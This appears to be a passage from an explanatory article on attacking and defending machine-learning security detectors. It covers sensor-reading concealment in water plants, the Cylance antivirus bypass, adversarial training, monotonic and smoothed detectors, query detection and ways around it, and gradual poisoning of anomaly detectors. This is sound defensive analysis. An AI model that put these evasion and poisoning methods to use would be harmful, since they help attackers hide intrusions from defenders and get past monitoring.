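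Probing a detector is harder on a live network than in a contest. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) points out that frequent probing can itself trigger alerts, and defenders can deliberately look for it. Defenders can also make the detector's responses less useful to attackers. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, combines several layers of checks and delays its verdict, so a spammer has trouble telling which attempt failed and why. A system that has to stop ransomware within seconds can't delay its response this way.

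### Concealing a manipulated water plant

In an industrial plant, an attacker may have to disguise physical events. Opening the wrong valve changes pressures and water levels, and a detector that reads the sensors can flag readings that are inconsistent with each other. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an attacker could hide such changes by falsifying the readings before they reached the detector.

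The detector is a neural network that has learned to reproduce normal readings. If sensor i reports rᵢ and the network reproduces it as vᵢ, the error over n sensors is

ε = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

The detector raises an alarm when this error, averaged over a recent period, exceeds a threshold taken from normal operation. Erba and colleagues used a simulated water network with 43 sensors and data from 82 sensors in WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The table gives the detector's recall, here the share of time steps under attack that it flagged. An attacker who has compromised one controller can falsify readings only from the sensors connected to it.

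| Concealment | Simulated, all sensors | Simulated, one controller | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay of old normal readings | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Search with full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Learned forgery without that knowledge | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Replay works very well for an attacker who controls every sensor, because yesterday's readings agree with one another. If the attacker controls only some of the sensors, the replayed values can clash with the true ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay causes more alarms if the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings. But in their results for a single controller, replay still lowered recall, though barely in WADI. Using the search, an attacker with full knowledge needed only 4 of WADI's 82 sensors to reduce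 recall to 0.12.

The learned forgery is closer to what an outsider could do. The attacker records normal readings and trains a network to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The attacker doesn't test forgeries on the plant's detector, because a failed attempt may raise the alarm. The same forgeries also worked against two detectors with different architectures. When the attacker had recorded only 16 hours of WADI's normal operation, the detector's recall fell to 0.24, compared with 0.31 when the attacker had all the data. More data should not make the forgeries less effective, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

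Erba and colleagues then ran five physical manipulations on the live testbed. The detector caught four of them when they were unconcealed, but none when they were concealed by either the search or the learned forgery. The test was small, and the attacker controlled all the sensors. For the recorded data, measuring recall by time step may also overstate how complete the evasion was. An operator needs only one alarm to notice an attack, so many attacks could still be noticed even at a recall of 0.12.

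### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. The firm's researchers had analysed the product's engine and model and found a strong bias towards one video game. They copied text strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files. This changed the files' scores enough for the product to accept them, even though the malware itself was unchanged.

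According to SC Media, the bias came from exemptions that Cylance itself had made for some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. It worked like the −1.5c term in the toy detector, but in a commercial product. An attacker could easily add the strings to a file, and they made the detector rate the file as safer even when the rest of it was known malware.

Skylight reported that its bypass worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, as quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%. Cylance also disputed that the bypass was "universal". Even at 50%, an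 attacker with a handful of malicious files would soon have one that evaded detection, and according to the notice, the attack takes little effort.

Cylance distributed a fix three days after learning of the problem. The fix added checks for tampering with features, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected it to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed other tricks. CERT based that prediction on other fields, such as face recognition, and had no test results for the repaired product.

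Later results against commercial antivirus software vary widely. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) summarizes several of them. In a 2024 study by Kozák and colleagues, disguised malware evaded one research classifier 53.84% of the time but leading antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average. Other attacks in the summary, from 2021 and 2022, reached evasion rates of 70% and up to 85% against commercial products. The studies used different malware, products and methods, so these numbers don't show whether products improved. But the 2024 study does show that success against a research model can be a poor predictor of success against a product, which may combine a model with signatures and other checks.

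### Whether real attackers need such methods

Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that criminals use much of this. For the 2023 paper, they searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that involved gradients or the kind of adversarial examples studied in research. They also obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades.

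Others make the same case for network detectors. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), real attackers lack access to a deployed model's gradients, outsiders can't freely query it, and simple changes made blindly are more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that a disguise may stop working when the defender retrains the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that researchers without malice staged many of the supposedly real-world cases. Skylight's work on Cylance would count as one.

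This is a good argument against treating every gradient attack as urgent, but a much weaker one against worrying about evasion in general. The phishing pages caused problems for a working detector without any mathematics, and adding strings to a file takes no more skill than completing two payroll tasks. Attackers can also manage without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best, though it assumes such an attacker and doesn't claim to have observed one. Attackers can sometimes get the model itself, too. Skylight could analyse Cylance's model because the company sold it as a product. A detector that runs only on a defender's own servers is harder to analyse this way.

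The evidence about real attackers also misses attacks that go undetected. Incident databases don't include intrusions that nobody notices, and the 9,000 phishing samples were pages the detector was uncertain about, so they exclude any it confidently accepted as harmless. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

A defender with limited time should first address the tricks that are easiest for attackers, especially those that rely on features an outsider can freely add to make a file or an account look harmless. Defenders also need a way to handle uncertain cases. The phishing company had experts review its 9,000 uncertain cases, but a responder that acts alone has to block such cases or let them through.

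## Hardening a detector against disguised inputs

The payroll intruder got past the toy detector by completing two routine tasks, which lowered the score from 5 to 2. The designer could train the detector on disguises like this one, or stop lowering the score for routine tasks. Other protections add noise to the detector's input, combine it with other detectors, or detect the failed attempts that come before a successful disguise. Most of these protections cause some false alarms, and several make false-trigger attacks easier.

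### Training on disguised attacks

Adversarial training adds disguised attacks to the training data and labels them as attacks. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise its average loss L, a measure of its errors. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst disguise of each example:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training example, y is its correct label, f_θ(x′) is the model's output, and E is the average over the training data. A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker may use. The inner part finds the attacker's best disguise, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. One round of training goes as follows:

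1. Take a batch of labelled examples, some malicious and some harmless.
2. For each malicious example, search the permitted changes for the one that fools the current model most.
3. Discard any result that no longer describes a working attack.
4. Add the remaining disguises to the batch, still labelled as malicious.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the whole batch.

The search has to start again in the next round, because the adjusted model has different weak points.

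The result depends on whether A(x) matches what attackers can do. Suppose the designer of the toy detector lets the search add at most two routine tasks. Training might then give each task a weight of −0.9 instead of −1.5. The intruder's old disguise now scores 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, so the responder disables the account. But if the intruder adds a third task, the score falls to 2.3 and the account stays open.

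Letting the search change too much is also harmful. If it can erase the uploads and the unfamiliar machines as well, it will produce empty rows labelled as attacks, and the model will learn to treat inactive accounts as suspicious.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, first version 2020) tests adversarial training on network traffic, together with two other protections. The researchers call their framework TIKI-TAKA. They trained three neural networks on a public collection of almost 17 million traffic flows, about 16% of them malicious. Each network classified about 98.7% of flows correctly.

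Zhang and colleagues then tried to disguise 50,000 malicious flows with five attack methods that needed only the detector's yes-or-no output. The attacks could change 22 features, most of them related to timing, by up to 20% each. The most successful attacks got 35.7% of the flows past one of the networks.

For adversarial training, the researchers made about 3.45 million disguised examples from another 250,000 malicious flows, added them to the training data, and retrained the networks. The table averages their published success rates over the five attacks. The ensemble passes a flow as benign only if all three networks classify it as benign. Query detection looks for an attacker's repeated attempts.

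| Protection | Attack success, average of single networks | Attack success, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.9% | 11.0% |
| Adversarial training | 18.9% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training and query detection | 4.7% | 4.6% |

Adversarial training helped the single networks somewhat and the ensemble not at all. Zhang and colleagues write that the attacks' success rate dropped "to" 5.78%, but their charts show that it dropped by an average of 5.78 percentage points across the networks and the ensemble. The gain may have been small partly because A(x) differed between training and the attacks. They let the training disguises alter any feature, because a defender doesn't know which ones an attacker will choose, and they accepted rows that weren't valid traffic.

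The retrained ensemble also raised more false alarms. If the test data had the same mix of benign and attack flows as the whole collection, the published precision implies that the ensemble flagged about 0.7% of benign flows before adversarial training and 1.1% afterwards. On a network with a million benign flows a day, the original would wrongly block about 7,000 of them and the retrained version about 11,000, so neither is fit to block traffic on its own.

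In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) simulated Android malware detectors that keep retraining while an attacker disguises every malicious app. They trained each detector on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, a simulated analyst labelled the 400 apps with the least certain predictions, and the detector retrained on those labels. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, using the method that Pierazzi and colleagues had tried on DREBIN.

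Without the disguised apps in the retraining data, the attack worked at least 95% of the time on almost every conventional detector. The benefit of including them depended on the detector. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% against DRMD, the most accurate of the published detectors, but only to about 80% against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it stayed at 100% against DREBIN. The simulated analyst labels every app correctly, but a good disguise might mislead a real analyst.

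Both studies disguised only malicious examples. Training on these teaches the model to treat more doubtful cases as hostile, which tends to make false triggers easier to cause. The min-max objective also allows a designer to start from harmless examples, search for hostile-looking activity that an outsider could add to them, such as entering wrong passwords for a clerk's account, and keep the label "harmless". This seems well worth trying for a detector that controls a responder, but it will only work if some feature distinguishes the added activity from a real attack.

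### Removing the credit for harmless activity

In a monotonic detector, added activity can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it. The toy detector isn't monotonic because routine tasks have a negative weight. Setting that weight to zero gives

score = 2a + b

The disguised intrusion, with two unfamiliar machines, one upload and two routine tasks, now scores 5 again. It would still score 5 with 200 routine tasks.

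The detector has also lost information that helped honest clerks. Suppose a clerk on payday contacts one new machine, sends two large reports and completes three routine tasks. The old detector scored this −0.5, but the new one scores it 4, so the responder disables the account. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 would spare the clerk and still catch the original intruder, but it would miss an intruder who contacts one new machine and uploads one file.

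Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out when monotonicity gives a guarantee. Write P ≼ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′. The guarantee needs two conditions:

- if P ≼ P′, then no feature of P′ is lower than the same feature of P
- if no feature falls, the score doesn't fall

Together they imply that an attacker can't get a detected program below the threshold with any number of permitted changes.

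The first condition rules out many common features. Adding text to a file can lower the proportion of suspicious strings in it, though not their count. Gimenez and colleagues warn about byte histograms for this reason, since an attacker who can't remove strings can still reduce one byte's share by adding strings made of other bytes. Network detectors rely heavily on averages, such as the mean gap between packets, which an attacker can raise or lower. This may be one reason monotonic detectors are more common for malware than for traffic.

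Gimenez and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one on suitably transformed features. The proof orders the features by the robust detector's scores, so it doesn't help a designer who has no robust detector yet.

Some changes raise one feature and lower another. For example, a malware author can replace one Windows function for opening files with a near-identical one, which lowers the count of the first function and raises the count of the second. A feature that adds the two counts together doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT framework learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It guarantees protection only if the training data covers every effect that the attacker's changes can have on the features, and Gimenez and colleagues don't claim certified protection in practice.

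Earlier monotonic detectors lost a lot of accuracy. Herzog and colleagues measured the loss for several designs and proposed a new one, MalSets, that loses less. The table gives F1 scores (precision and recall combined into one number) for their 30-month test without an attacker. The evasion rates are for the attacker with full knowledge of the model, when disguised apps are kept out of the retraining.

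| Design | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so they would hold no matter how much code the attacker added. This helps because Herzog and colleagues calculated how the added code would change each app's features rather than testing rebuilt apps.

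MalSets treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A general-purpose text model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns that list into 200 non-negative signals. For each signal, the detector keeps only the highest value that any string in the app produced, and it adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a string can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so it can't lower the total. An ordinary neural network effectively sums the contributions of all the strings, so harmless ones can cancel suspicious ones.

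MalSets also recovers some of the lost information by reading every string. The older designs read only 10,000 strings chosen during training, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Unread strings matter because a monotonic detector must score an app at least as high as any other app whose visible features it contains. If a harmless app contains all the visible features of a malicious one, the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with the 10,000-string vocabulary, but only 3% when the detector reads every string.

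A drop in F1 score doesn't show how much of the loss comes from false alarms. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), an ordinary neural network wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless PDFs, while monotonic classifiers built from decision trees wrongly flagged just under 2%. At those rates, a responder that quarantines attachments would wrongly quarantine 70 of every 100,000 harmless documents with the neural network and nearly 2,000 with the monotonic classifiers. The collection was small, and the two kinds of classifier differ in more than monotonicity, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

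Whether the monotonic constraint is worthwhile depends on how much malware is disguised. Without an attacker, the ordinary version of the MalSets design scores about 10 points higher on F1 than the monotonic version. When Herzog and colleagues disguised all the malware and retrained the detectors on it, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 36.7%, slightly below the monotonic version's 38.4%. It fell further, to 30.3%, when the attacker kept adding code until the detector's confidence was high enough that the app wouldn't go to an analyst. If only a small share of malware uses these disguises, the ordinary version probably catches more overall.

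Monotonicity does not protect against an attacker who removes suspicious activity. The payroll intruder could use one new machine instead of two and split the stolen file into uploads too small to count as large. The score would then be 2, below the threshold of 3. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model and call removing malicious features from working malware an open problem.

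A monotonic detector is also easier to use against a legitimate user. If an attacker tricks the clerk into opening a web page that contacts two unfamiliar machines, the account's score rises to at least 4, and ordinary work cannot lower it. With the original weights, one routine task would have kept the account open.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't reverse a clear majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind for any underlying classifier.

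Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed detector's answer then can't change within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

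For a neural network, the defender can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. The guarantee therefore holds only at a chosen confidence level, and the number of samples limits the radius. If all of 200 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.966 at 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 0.91, even if the true probability is 1. Running a large model 200 times is also a lot of computation for a single login or connection.

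A radius of 0.64 would be useless for the toy detector. Its features are counts, so the smallest change an attacker can make, such as adding one payroll task, moves the input by a distance of 1, which is outside the guarantee.

Dividing every count by 10 would bring six extra tasks within the radius. But the original intrusion would then be only about 0.22 away from an account that did nothing, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would hide the difference. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes hostile and normal events harder to tell apart. Gimenez and colleagues cite earlier work on Windows malware in which smoothing significantly lowered the detector's accuracy.

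The shape of the guaranteed region also fits network traffic poorly. Many points near a real flow describe traffic that couldn't exist, as with the altered Slowloris rows. The distance gives equal weight to features an attacker can change freely, such as timing, and features the attack depends on. This kind of guarantee suits images better because a person may notice a large change. Gimenez and colleagues point out that nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program that way, so its author has no reason to keep the change small.

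*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to a traffic detector built on a language model. One experiment compared the certificates with the results of actual attacks. The detector classified each flow by majority vote over 20 noisy copies, with σ = 0.25, and the attacks used disguises prepared against a substitute model. The share of flows that withstood the attacks was higher than the certified share in every case, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset.

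A valid guarantee should produce this result, but the gap is hard to interpret. The certified share counts flows that the detector misclassified from the start or gave no answer for as failures, while the attack test included only flows that the detector had classified correctly. Disguises created using a substitute model are also a fairly mild test, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

A smoothing guarantee protects correct decisions about both normal and hostile events. If the detector rightly treats a login as normal, a change within the radius can't make it treat the login as hostile. But an attacker trying to trigger a false response can usually send as much suspicious traffic as needed, so the limit on distance is no more realistic than it is for evasion. The defender must also decide what happens when the vote is too close to certify an answer. Blocking such events makes the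 attack easier, because the attacker only has to make a legitimate event look uncertain.

### Combining detectors

TIKI-TAKA combines three networks in an ensemble so that a disguised input has to fool all of them at once. The ensemble reduced average attack success from 26.9% to 11.0% without any retraining, and its precision fell only from about 96.8% to 96.4%.

If the three networks had failed independently, fewer than 2% of the disguised flows would have got past all of them. The actual rate was much higher, partly because Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks afresh against the whole ensemble. The networks also share weaknesses, which isn't surprising because all three use the same features. Depending on the pair, 22% to 70% of the disguises made for one network also fooled another. A second detector that uses a different source of data, such as activity on the laptop itself, would probably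 help more than a fourth neural network reading the same traffic.

The voting rule decides which kind of attack becomes harder. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of three detectors, whether by hiding an attack or by making something harmless look hostile, and the three chances are independent:

| The responder acts when | Evasion succeeds | A false trigger succeeds |
|---|---|---|
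| Any detector flags the event | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

TIKI-TAKA uses the first rule, which is the worst of the three for false triggers. A majority rule makes both attacks less likely to succeed than a single detector does, and it seems the better default for a system that acts by itself. An organisation could also send an alert when any detector flags an event and block only when two agree. Shared weaknesses would make the real benefits smaller than those in the table.

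### Looking for signs of tampering

Another kind of additional detector checks whether someone has manipulated the input. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features because attackers find them hard to change, and a few of these are signs of manipulation, such as a missing digital signature or changes to the header that Windows programs carry for compatibility with the old DOS system. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) describes a study that built a detector for adversarial network traffic and tested several such detectors at different points in an intrusion detection system.

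An extra detector adds its own false alarms. In the earlier base-rate example, the original detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless events, and about 9% of its flags were right. If a tampering detector wrongly flags another 0.1% and the responder acts on either flag, only about 5% of the blocks will be right. Catching attacks that the original detector missed could raise that figure only slightly, because the original already catches 99% of them.

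The attacker can also search for a disguise that fools the tampering detector as well as the main model. In image recognition, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of manipulated inputs in 2017. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a warning that defences can fail when the attacker designs a new loss function to defeat them.

Signs of tampering also don't prove that a file is harmful. Someone with access to a shared folder could remove the signature from a legitimate program so that the responder quarantines it. A missing signature is a better reason to inspect a file further than to block it.

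### Catching the search for a disguise

An attacker who probes a live detector sends many slightly different versions of the same flow. TIKI-TAKA's query detection looks for this repetition. For each source address, it keeps the last 500 flows and reduces each one to three numbers, chosen so that similar flows end up close together. It then calculates each new flow's average distance to its 200 nearest neighbours from the same address. If that distance is below a threshold, the system classifies the traffic as probing and blocks the address.

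The system caught four of the five attack methods at their 201st query, as soon as it had enough flows to compare, and the fifth by about the 208th. With both adversarial training and query detection, one attack method never succeeded and the other four succeeded about 6% of the time when the networks only had to separate hostile flows from benign ones.

Most of that remaining 6% probably has little to do with disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the attacks that still succeeded after query detection needed only one query, which means the detector had already misclassified the original flow. These flows were mainly infiltration traffic. Restoring a timing feature that had been left out of the experiments raised detection of infiltration above 97% and helped more with this category than the three protections combined.

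They repeated the tests on an older dataset of similar traffic. Infiltration was again the only category in which any attack succeeded against all the protections. This is encouraging, but the two datasets are too alike to show how the system would perform on another organisation's network.

None of these tests simulated an attacker who knew about the query detector. Its most obvious weakness is that it counts queries per address. The most efficient attack needed about 360 queries on average to disguise a flow, so an attacker who split them between two addresses would often stay below 200 on each. The slowest needed about 95,000 and would require about 475 addresses, but someone who controls a botnet could still use that many. The attacker could also send two unrelated flows after each query. Only about 167 of the 500 stored flows would then be queries, too few to fill the 200 nearest neighbours.

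Zhang and colleagues report no false alarms from query detection, but they tested it on streams of traffic simulated from their training data. Real networks contain backup jobs and monitoring tools that send nearly identical traffic all day. A defender would have to exempt these, and an attacker might then imitate them or take over an exempt machine.

Query detection can also make false-trigger attacks easier. A whole office may share one internet address, so a single visitor who sends 201 similar flows could get everyone blocked. If the protocol lets senders forge the source address, the attacker doesn't have to be in the office. Slowing traffic from the address or requiring a login would do less harm than blocking it.

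Defenders can also reduce what each query reveals. Hiding the confidence score is sensible but not enough, because all five attacks in TIKI-TAKA worked with yes-or-no answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system could wait for a few more queries before blocking a flagged address. The attacker then has trouble telling which query led to the block, much as with Facebook's delayed verdicts on spam. However, the extra queries still reach the network, and any of them might succeed.

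None of this helps if the attacker finds a disguise without querying the defender's detector, either by analysing the product, as Skylight did, or by using a substitute model. If the first attempt then succeeds, there is no series of similar queries for the defender to notice.

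## Poisoned training data and tampered models

An attacker who can influence what a detector learns may not need to make an attack look normal, because they can shift what the detector classifies as normal until it includes the attack.

Anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable to poisoned training data because they have to keep learning. When a company opens an office abroad or moves its files to a new cloud service, activity that was rare last month becomes routine, and a detector that never learned about the change would flag it every day. Engineers call such changes concept drift. In *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*, Dey, Velay and colleagues (2020) describe the dilemma this created for their team at Airbus. A fixed model of behaviour goes out of date, but a model that learns continuously lets an attacker gradually introduce traces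 of an attack until the whole attack looks normal. Researchers call this "frog-boiling", after the folk tale about the frog in slowly heated water.

### How far small steps can move "normal"

Suppose a detector checks the size of uploads from a finance department. It keeps a running average of the sizes it has accepted, called the centre, and accepts a new upload if it is within a radius r of the centre. The centre is 100 MB and r is 50 MB, so the detector accepts uploads from 50 to 150 MB. An intruder wants to send out a 160 MB database in a single upload.

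The intruder starts by uploading 150 MB of junk, the largest size that passes. This raises the average slightly, so the next junk upload can be slightly larger. But the department's own uploads, which still average 100 MB, pull the average back down.

Let D be the distance the centre has moved so far, and suppose each accepted upload moves the centre 1/n of the way towards itself. A junk upload at the edge is r ahead of the centre, so it moves the centre forward by r/n. A legitimate upload is on average D behind the centre, so it moves the centre back by D/n. If the attacker supplies a share q of the accepted uploads, the expected movement per upload is

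[q × r − (1 − q) × D] / n

The centre stops moving, on average, when this is zero, which gives

D = q × r / (1 − q)

| Attacker's share q | Final shift | Largest upload accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r | 152.6 MB |
| 10% | 0.11r | 155.6 MB |
| 20% | 0.25r | 162.5 MB |
| 50% | r | 200 MB |

The intruder has to supply about 17% of the uploads to get the 160 MB database out. If the intruder supplies only 10%, the attack fails no matter how long it continues.

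The size of the detector's memory, n, affects only how fast the centre shifts. With n = 10,000 and 1,000 uploads a day, 10% of them from the attacker, the centre covers 59% of its final shift in 10 days, 83% in 20 and 93% in 30.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved this limit for detectors that measure many features at once. The proof makes several assumptions:

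- Legitimate events are independent of each other, always lie within r of the original centre, and keep averaging at that centre, so there is no drift.
- The attacker's share stays fixed.
- The attacker always knows where the centre is and puts every event exactly at the edge.
- The detector accepts every legitimate event, even after the centre has moved away from it.

The third assumption favours the attacker, so a real attacker would usually achieve less. The last assumption favours the defender, and Kloft and Laskov call it artificial.

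If the attacker supplies all the accepted events, no legitimate events move the centre back, and it moves by r for every n events. A detector that never discards old events is harder to move. Kloft and Laskov show that after i attack events its centre has moved by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is now the number of events it started with. Moving the centre five radii would take at least 147n events instead of 5n. But moving it 0.2 radii takes about 0.22n instead of 0.2n, so keeping old events hardly helps when the attack is already close to the boundary. It also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to real changes.

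Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and on 20 classes of exploit. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. All the exploits were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and the formula implies that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. In a simulation with the exploit that needed 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The formula was accurate in this test, but a few thousand requests to one server can't show how often its assumptions hold elsewhere.

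Limiting how much of the training data each source can supply could also defend against this attack. By the formula, with a limit of 5% per source, one compromised machine can shift the centre by only about 0.05r, which is too little for any of the 20 exploits. Two machines could shift it by 0.11r, enough for five of the exploits. The detector can still score every event from a busy source, and only the learning step has to ignore events over the limit.

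A cap on how much training data each source can supply works only if attackers can't easily add sources. Managed laptops and employee accounts are reasonable sources to cap, but internet addresses are too easy to rent or forge. A cap also can't protect a profile of a single user. If the detector learns what is normal for a payroll clerk from the clerk's account alone, an intruder who controls that account may supply half of the data or more. The detector would also need to compare the account with something the intruder can't influence as easily, such as the behaviour of other clerks.

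The formula doesn't apply to other kinds of detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, estimates how many poisoned samples an attacker would need against three other common detection methods, and compares the estimates with the number actually needed on standard datasets.

### What automatic blocking does to the training data

Events flagged by a detector that only raises alerts can still enter the training data, but a detector that blocks them usually keeps them out. Blocking therefore makes poisoning easier, because the detector starts to block the legitimate events that would pull the centre back.

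Suppose the department's uploads are spread evenly between 50 and 150 MB. Once the centre has moved to 110 MB, the detector blocks everything below 60 MB. That is 10% of the legitimate uploads, and they are the smallest ones, which would have pulled hardest. The balance becomes

q × r = (1 − q) × (D/2) × (1 − D/(2r))

where q is the attacker's share of the uploads that arrive. With a 10% share, the centre now settles at about 0.25r instead of 0.11r, and the largest accepted upload is 162.7 MB, so the intruder gets the database out. The right-hand side can never exceed (1 − q) × r/4, so above a 20% share there is no balance at all, and the attacker can drag the centre as far as needed.

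The same shift also makes the responder block about 13% of the department's legitimate uploads at 0.25r. An attacker who cares more about disruption than theft can therefore use poisoning as a slow false-trigger attack.

Kloft and Laskov's answer is to watch the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a cap α, the system loads a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. They prove that the expected shift is then at most

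r × [q + α(1 − q)] / [(1 − q)(1 − α)]

With a 10% share and a cap of 0.5%, this is about 0.12r, almost as good as if the detector accepted every legitimate event. In the upload example, the cap would stop the attack much sooner, after the centre had moved only 0.5 MB, because some legitimate uploads are right at the edge. If all legitimate uploads were between 80 and 120 MB, the centre could move 30 MB before the first false alarm, and only a limit on the attacker's share would help.

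The cap requires an accurate false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov estimated the rate on 500 requests known to be harmless, so a rate of 0.5% means two or three false alarms. A live system needs many more requests, and it needs people to determine which blocked events were harmless. An attacker can also trigger the cap deliberately to keep the detector from learning about real changes.

Using the system's own verdicts as training labels can do further damage. If engineers labeled every blocked event in the earlier base-rate example as an attack, about 91% of the labels would be wrong, even if no attacker had poisoned the data. If analysts checked the events first, with the error rates that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed, about 36% of the events they confirmed as attacks would still be harmless.

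A wrong block also tends to lead to more wrong blocks. If the responder blocks logins from a new branch office, those logins never enter the record of normal behaviour, so the next ones look just as unusual. An attack that the detector misses enters the training data as normal, which makes the next similar attack a little harder to detect.

Even when analysts supply labels, the system's verdicts can determine which events they see. In Herzog and colleagues' malware simulation, attackers kept disguised apps away from analysts by making the detector classify them with high confidence. Analysts should therefore also label a random sample of events, including some that the system accepted with high confidence and some that it blocked. The training record should state whether each label came from a person, a confirmed outcome or the model.

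### ANTIDOTE and robust statistics

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured how well poisoning works against a detector for an internet backbone and built a more resistant version. Their data came from Abilene, a US research network with 12 access points. Each week of data contained 2,016 measurements, one every five minutes.

The original detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic across all links varies most. Four directions captured most of the variation in Abilene's traffic. The detector treats variation in these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them.

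An attacker who wants to send a flood of traffic from one access point to another unnoticed can spend the week beforehand adding bursts of junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes traffic on that route more variable, so when the detector retrains at the end of the week, it learns to treat large swings there as normal.

In the most powerful attack, the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. When chaff raised average link traffic by 10%, the detector missed 38% of floods, ten times the share it missed without chaff. With about 30% more traffic, it missed over 90%. Rubinstein and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic and note that so much chaff would probably attract attention. They consider an attacker who sees only one link the more practical threat, and found that this attacker also did quite well.

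Rubinstein and colleagues' version of frog-boiling starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector removes whatever it flags before retraining, but the chaff it misses stays in the training data and makes it more tolerant the following week. This raised the miss rate as much as the one-week attacks did, with far less chaff. They had to test it on synthetic traffic, because Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector didn't work consistently from week to week even without an attacker. In such a network, it would be hard to tell poisoning from ordinary drift.

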